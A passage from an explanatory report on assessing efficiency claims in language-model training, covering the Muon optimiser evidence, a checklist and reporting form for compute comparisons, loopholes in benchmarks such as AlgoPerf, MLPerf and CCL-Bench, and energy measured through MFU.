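A method can also save training compute by producing a model that needs more compute to run. Suppose a baseline with 8 billion parameters trains on a trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOPs. A new method reaches the same loss with half the training FLOPs but needs 12 billion parameters. It saves 2.4 × 10^22 FLOPs in training, but the trained model uses 8 billion more FLOPs than the baseline for every token it processes. After 3 trillion tokens, this extra compute equals the training saving.

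Li and colleagues faced this problem because their fastest-training models were the largest. They trained models of several sizes for the same time, about 11.6 days, then compressed them by storing weights in fewer bits and setting the smallest weights to zero. At most memory limits, a heavily compressed large model was more accurate than a lightly compressed small one. However, they measured memory use at inference, not running time, and scattered zeros may not make a model faster.

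### A saving that lasted

Muon's advantage has held up better than that of most other methods discussed here, although the original multiplier of 2 has not been confirmed at large scale. Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2. PyTorch reports that Zhipu AI used it for GLM-4.5 and the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that DeepSeek-V4 used it too.

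Use by large developers shows that Muon works at scale and that they considered it worth the effort. It doesn't give a multiplier, since few companies would train a second flagship model with AdamW just to compare. Liu and colleagues made such a comparison with a smaller, 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the version trained with Muon scored 37.2 on a programming test, compared with 29.3 for AdamW, while their scores on a general knowledge test were almost equal. But the learning rate had not finished decaying in either run, so the final gap might have been different.

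*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It comes from NVIDIA, which invented neither optimiser, and compares Muon with AdamW on a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. When both used batches of 25 million tokens, Muon had the lower training loss and a higher average score in mathematics (82.5 against 79.7), while the programming scores were equal. Muon also kept working well with batches two and three times as large, and larger batches let developers spread training over more chips.

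On a 72-billion-parameter model trained with a trillion tokens, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW even with batches twice as large. The model trained with Muon scored 63.5 in programming, against 59.0 with AdamW, but 80.8 in mathematics, against 84.0. Khona and colleagues do not report a multiplier. They transferred learning rates between optimisers by matching the size of the updates instead of tuning each optimiser separately, so either might do better with its own search.

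These results do not directly contradict the prediction that Muon would lose its advantage at 7 billion parameters. That prediction was for about 20 tokens per parameter, while Khona and colleagues used 125 to 1,000 per active parameter, and Wen and colleagues had found that Muon's speedup grows with the amount of text. Khona and colleagues also used far larger batches.

Muon has several kinds of evidence that Sophia and RHO loss lacked. Independent groups found a gain, including one that set out to test exaggerated claims and tuned AdamW carefully. Researchers tested Muon on models thousands of times larger than those in the first small experiments, and engineers measured its effect on running time at that scale. A developer can reasonably expect Muon to save some compute in a large run, but cannot count on a factor of two.

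### Questions to ask about a multiplier

1. What was the target loss, and how does the multiplier change at a higher or lower one? If the paper gives only one target, a reader can often estimate others from its loss curves.
2. How large is the gap in loss at equal compute, and how much does the loss vary between repeated runs? If the two are similar, the multiplier could be noise.
3. How many settings did the researchers try for each method? The baseline's learning rate deserves particular attention, and its loss should be close to the best that others have published for a similar model and dataset.
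4. Did every run finish its learning-rate schedule before the researchers measured the loss?
5. How many model sizes did they test, and was the multiplier rising or falling at the largest? Two sizes are too few to show whether a trend is steady.
6. Does "compute" mean steps, tokens, FLOPs or hours? If it doesn't mean hours, how much longer does each step take with the new method?
7. Who paid for tuning, helper models, teachers and data selection, and how many training runs will share those costs?
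8. Is the finished model the same size as the baseline, and does it cost the same to run?
9. Does the baseline already include the other improvements that the reader uses?
10. Has a group with no stake in the method repeated the result, and at what scale?

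## What to report so that others can check the comparison

Missing details can make an efficiency result impossible to check. Barba Roque and Cruz tried to replicate a formula that corrects FLOPs for parallel work, but the original study did not report its deep learning library or driver version. Its published code left a factor of 2 out of the FLOP count and multiplied every predicted time by 0.0375, a constant that does not appear in the paper. Barba Roque and Cruz had to guess at several steps, so it is hard to tell how much of the formula's failure on their newer graphics card came from the card and how much from the guesses.

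### A reporting form

Authors who compare two models should fill in this form for both.

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Total, active and embedding parameters | Treating lookup tables or idle experts as if they did arithmetic for every token |
| Number format of the weights and the cache | Misjudging memory by a factor of two or four |
| FLOPs per token, with the formula, the text length and any operations left out | Comparing counts that follow different conventions |
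| Training tokens and total training FLOPs | Mistaking longer training for a better design |
| Type and number of chips | Crediting the model with the speed of the hardware |
| Software versions and kernels | Crediting the model with the quality of its code |
| Throughput and latency, with batch size and text lengths | Applying a result for one request to a busy server |
| Peak memory and how it was measured | Choosing a model that does not fit |
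| Settings tried for every method, and the compute this took | Beating a badly tuned baseline |
| Final quality, with the spread across random seeds | Mistaking luck for an improvement |

Tuning alone can change which method performs better. AlgoPerf, a benchmark of training algorithms, measures how long each one takes to reach a set quality on nine tasks. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, tried 100 settings for each of four algorithms. For each task, they divided the time allowed by the time the algorithm needed, which they sometimes estimated from a fitted curve, so a higher score means faster training. With the best setting for each task, Muon averaged 1.97 and NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, averaged 1.51. With one setting for all nine tasks, Muon averaged 0.93 and NAdamW 0.99.

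The choice of software library can also affect the comparison. The PyTorch and JAX versions of AlgoPerf's top-ranked algorithm reached the target on different sets of tasks, which Kasimbeg and colleagues attribute to differences in running time between the two libraries.

The last line of the form requires repeated training because timing a single run carefully is not enough. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018) found that the number of passes through the data needed to reach a target varied up to 45 times as much as the time per pass.

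### A filled example

Chen and colleagues collected ideas from the searches in Auto-Research Arena and had an AI system combine them into a better language model. Each candidate was trained for up to an hour. They then compared the best design with the benchmark's reference program. The speed, latency and memory figures below for the reference program come from its ten-minute version.

| | Reference program | New design |
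|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 50.33 million | 50.33 million |
| Active and embedding parameters | Not stated | Not stated |
| Number format | Not stated | Not stated |
| FLOPs per training token | 239 million, without the optimiser, normalisation and other simple operations | Not stated |
| Text length in training | Not stated | Not stated |
| Total training FLOPs | Not stated; about 5.3 × 10^17 for an hour | Not stated |
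| Chip | One A100 with 80 GB | Apparently the same |
| Software versions and kernels | Not stated | Not stated |
| Training throughput | About 656,000 tokens per second | Not stated |
| Latency, 1,536 tokens in and 512 out | 642 ms | Not stated |
| Peak training memory | 43.96 GiB | Not stated |
| Settings tried | One; earlier tuning not stated | 305 valid candidates, plus the earlier searches |
| Loss on held-out text, bits per byte | 0.9295 | 0.9112 |
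| Variation across seeds | Not measured | Not measured |

A reader can work out some of the missing entries. The reference's FLOP count implies that at least 10.5 million of its parameters are in lookup tables. Its training loss was 2.675 after the same amount of text as the new design and 2.617 after the same number of FLOPs. It had therefore been trained on more text by the second point, so the new design must do more arithmetic per token. Chen and colleagues have published their code, which should provide many of the other entries.

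The tuning line is the main reason for caution. The new design is the best of 305 candidates, apparently chosen using the same held-out loss the paper reports, while the reference stayed fixed. Luck cannot explain the whole gain, since 203 of the candidates beat the reference. But nobody knows how much 305 tuning attempts would have improved the reference, or whether the new design runs more slowly.

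The comparison at equal data has another weakness. Both of the reference model's training losses seem to come from one run, so at least the first was probably measured before the learning rate had finished decaying. That would exaggerate the new design's advantage.

### What four benchmarks prevent and miss

In Auto-Research Arena, a program cannot reduce its parameter count by using more training FLOPs or memory than the reference, and its loss must stay below 1.05 bits per byte. In the inference tasks, its step-by-step predictions must also nearly match those of its full forward pass, so it cannot gain speed by using a cruder calculation.

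The loss limit can be gamed because it is an average over ordinary text. One search cut the memory kept for a request of 2,048 tokens from 33,790 KiB to 1 KiB, or half a byte per token, which is too little to store even an ordinary list of the tokens. The resulting model probably uses only the last few words, which is enough to meet the limit but not to recall a fact from earlier in the text. A recall test would detect this failure.

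A search can also favor programs that happen to suit its short training runs or its single seed. One program found in ten-minute runs stayed ahead of the reference for about 51 minutes of a one-hour run, but finished at 0.9478 bits per byte, worse than the reference's 0.9295. In another search, the smallest admissible model passed narrowly, with a loss of 1.0497, so it might fail with a different seed.

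CCL-Bench supplies the missing information about the set-up. Each entry includes an execution trace (a record of every operation and when it ran), the scripts that launched the run, and a card listing the model's dimensions, batch size, text length, driver and software. Anyone with access to the traces can calculate a new measure without repeating the runs. For example, Ding and colleagues found that one serving program, SGLang, ran a mixture-of-experts model slightly faster than another, vLLM. In the traces, SGLang spent 38.8% of its time on communication and vLLM spent 53.7%.

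However, CCL-Bench does not measure model quality, so a contributor could submit a fast run with settings that train the model badly. Its MFU for GPUs also depends on the model dimensions that the contributor enters on the card.

The tool's MFU figures for GPUs and Google's TPUs are not comparable. For GPUs, it divides FLOPs by the time of the whole step. For TPUs, it divides by only the time spent running operations with recorded FLOPs, which leaves out waiting. On the same mixture-of-experts model, TPUs averaged 22.6% MFU and A100s 5.2%, yet a step took 1.09 seconds on TPUs and 0.12 seconds on A100s. Ranking the chips by MFU would put the slower one first, although the averages may cover different set-ups.

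MLPerf and AlgoPerf measure time to a fixed quality, so a system cannot win by training a worse model faster. Entrants in MLPerf's Closed division must all train the same model, according to *Benchmark Suite Results* by MLCommons, the industry group behind MLPerf. MLCommons drops the fastest and slowest of several runs and averages the rest. It also adjusts the results of runs that reach the target quality in unusually few passes through the data. It still estimates the uncertainty at very roughly 5% for most tasks.

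*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) sets quality targets close to the best known results. It shows that accuracy on one task varied much more between runs early in training, so an easy target would make the measured training times less reliable.

An entrant can still get a better MLPerf time by using more chips. NVIDIA trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 to its target in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 chips (about 276 chip-hours), and Llama 3.1 8B to its own target in 4.46 minutes on 1,024 chips (about 76 chip-hours). Both tasks are far shorter than the models' full training. In the November 2026 round, NVIDIA (2026) reported up to twice the performance of its previous generation. The Closed division fixes the model, so such a gain reflects hardware and software and doesn't help in choosing an architecture.

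AlgoPerf also fixes the hardware at four A100s and lets entrants change only the training algorithm. In its self-tuning track, each entry must use one configuration for all nine tasks, apart from batch size, and any tuning during a run counts towards its time. These rules make it hard to beat a weak baseline by tuning more. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that only the winner of this track was competitive with the baseline in the first competition.

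The score depends heavily on where the organisers set the targets, since an algorithm that just misses one gets no credit for that task. When Kasimbeg and colleagues relaxed every target by 12%, Muon rose from sixth to first. Because the nine tasks are public, entrants can also tune their one configuration to them.

Even an entry's name can be misleading. The runner-up was called AdEMAMix, after a method that adds a second, slower average of past gradients. This entry phased in the slow average over 500,000 steps, but no task was expected to take more than about 113,000. It was therefore, in effect, a well-tuned AdamW.

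### Energy

Energy use affects both electricity bills and emissions, and FLOPs are only a rough guide to it. For one chip:

energy per useful FLOP = power ÷ (MFU × peak FLOP/s)

A chip that does little useful arithmetic still draws a lot of power. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) reports almost 3,000 short training tests on six types of GPU. With 128 texts per batch, an A100 averaged 28.1% MFU and drew 307 watts. With one text, it averaged 0.4% MFU and still drew 189 watts, so each useful FLOP took roughly 40 times as much energy. Total FLOPs can therefore predict energy only for runs that use the same chip and number format and have similar utilisation.

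MFU predicts power better because it reflects how busy the arithmetic units are. Enskat and Wiesner fitted a straight line relating power to MFU for each GPU, with average errors between 3.5% and 13.7%. The slopes ranged from 1.21 to 4.49 watts per percentage point of MFU, so each type of chip needs its own calibration. Fitting separate lines for each number format and batch size reduced the error to about 1%, but each of these lines was fitted to only six configurations, so the error may be larger for a new model.

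The text lengths stated in the study also look doubtful. With 128 texts of 2,048 tokens per batch, the output scores of the Qwen2.5 models would take about 80 GB in a 16-bit format, but one of the cards tested had only 12 GB. The study also tested GPT-2, which accepts at most 1,024 tokens. The inputs were probably much shorter than stated, which would explain why length made no measurable difference. A single long text might use the chip far better than the single texts in these tests did.

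Enskat and Wiesner warn that their model does not cover memory-bound decoding, and they did not test training across several chips. In these cases it is better to measure average power and multiply it by running time to get the energy used. On two of their cards, the GPU's own power readings differed from an external meter's by a roughly constant amount, which was the power drawn by the rest of the computer. Anyone reporting an energy figure should therefore state whether it includes the host machine, networking and cooling.

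Vendors often quote throughput per watt, or tokens per joule for a language model. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports a more than tenfold gain over the previous generation on AI agent tasks. Throughput per watt rises with batch size, as throughput does, so a buyer also needs to know the latency at which the system reached the quoted figure.

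### Cost, secrecy and a minimum version

Most lines of the form add little work because they need no additional training, only a record of what the researchers did. Tracing slowed training by only 0.22% in a test by Ding and colleagues with a 1.88-billion-parameter model on two GPUs. Storage is a bigger burden, since one trace can reach 10 GB, and a run on more than 500 chips can produce almost 100 GB.

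Repeating a large training run with several seeds is usually too expensive, but a developer can repeat a smaller one instead. Three runs, each with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens, take about 3% of the main run's compute in total. Variation between small models is an imperfect guide to variation between large ones, but it is much more useful than having no estimate.

The objection about trade secrets is stronger, because a trace can reveal how a company's cluster is built and which operations its model performs. That is a good reason to withhold a trace, but a weak one for withholding the batch size or the number of settings tried on the baseline. CCL-Bench can accept calculated measures without the trace, but then nobody can audit them. A company that will not disclose its architecture can still publish the speed and price of its service, but it cannot expect others to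 accept a claim that the architecture itself is more efficient.

A minimum version has five lines:

1. Total, active and embedding parameters, with the number format.
2. FLOPs per token, the text length, anything the count leaves out, and the number of training tokens.
3. A measured speed for each model on the same chips, with the number of chips, batch size, text lengths and software versions.
4. The number of settings tried for each method.
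5. Final quality on the same test, and the number of seeds.

Authors who did not measure something should write "not measured", because readers cannot tell from a blank whether the authors skipped the test or left out an unfavourable result.
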